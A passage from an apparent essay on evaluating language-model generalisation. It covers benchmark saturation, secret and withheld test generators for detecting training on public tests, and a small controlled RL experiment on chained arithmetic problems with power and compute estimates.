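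This process is not always quick or harmful. According to Hardt, ImageNet supported real progress for nearly a decade under intense competition. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* gives GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, as an example of a durable test. Its makers built it in late 2023, before current reasoning models existed, and models took about two years to saturate it. GPQA took a lot of expert effort to build, and a test of one narrow facet would probably not last as long.

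Evaluators can slow training on a test by keeping part of it secret. They can use secret problems from a public generator to detect whether a model has memorised particular items, but a model that practised on the generator will do well on both the public and the secret problems. A secret generator can expose that practice. If a model family rises from 40% to 70% on the public generators and from 42% to 50% on the secret ones, 22 of the 30 points gained are specific to the public generators. This calculation needs scores from before the public generators were released, because the two sets may differ in difficulty or in how easily models improve on them.

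Holding back a whole facet is an even stronger check. A team could publish tests with changed numbers and longer problems without disclosing that it also tests contradictory premises. If developers' efforts raise only the published scores, they have fixed the weakness only in the forms the published tests cover.

This protection is temporary. A company that runs a commercial model receives every prompt, so testing the model may reveal the secret generator. Each published score also gives developers some information. A withheld generator is best used for only a few important comparisons, then released and replaced.

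### A minimal design

A team with a few GPUs can settle a specific disagreement, even though it can't rank the leading algorithms. For example, it is unclear why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model did not learn to chain arithmetic problems through RL. Their training problems started at three parts, so the model may have lacked an easier first step. To test this, the team could train one group of models on problems with two to five parts and another on problems with three to five, using the same number of problems and the same 1.5B starting model.

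The original task had only 11 possible answers. The new version would require a correct answer to every part so that guessing would rarely succeed. A random guess at a three-part problem would be right about once in 1,331 attempts. The starting model and every trained model would then take the same four tests.

| Test | What changes from training | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five parts, new numbers | Only the numbers | 1,000 |
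| Six to eight parts | Length | 1,000 |
| Three to five parts, new wording | Wording | 1,000 |
| Chains of list operations | The operations, from a withheld generator | 1,000 |

The main comparison, fixed in advance, is the difference between the two groups on six to eight parts. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.6 points, five training runs per group give well above 90% power to detect a 5-point difference. Fewer runs might then be enough, but the team can't know the standard deviation in advance, and five runs keep the power near 80% even if it is 2.6 points. If it is 5 points, the 95% interval would extend about 7 points either side of the result, so the team could still recognise a large effect but could not rule out a small one.

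Training takes most of the compute. If every run generates about 87,000 answers, as the Generalization Spectrum runs did by step 170, ten runs generate 870,000. Testing 11 models once on 4,000 problems takes 44,000 answers, about 5% of the training total. Halving the number of problems would therefore save almost no compute, but dropping from five runs to one would make the main result nearly worthless.

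A few inexpensive precautions prevent the most common errors in interpretation. A worked example in every prompt keeps the starting model from failing because of the answer format. A pilot with 100 problems per test shows whether the starting model's pass rate leaves room for both gains and losses. If the pass rate is zero on the longest problems, the team should shorten them. A second program, written independently, can recalculate every answer, and one person can check 25 problems per test for unclear wording. The team should also decide in advance at which training step to test the models.

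If ten runs are too many, the team can compare just one method with the starting model. This takes only about four runs for similar statistical power, because the starting model does not vary from run to run. Those runs could show whether RL that begins with two-part problems extends to longer chains, but not whether beginning with three-part problems would have done as well.
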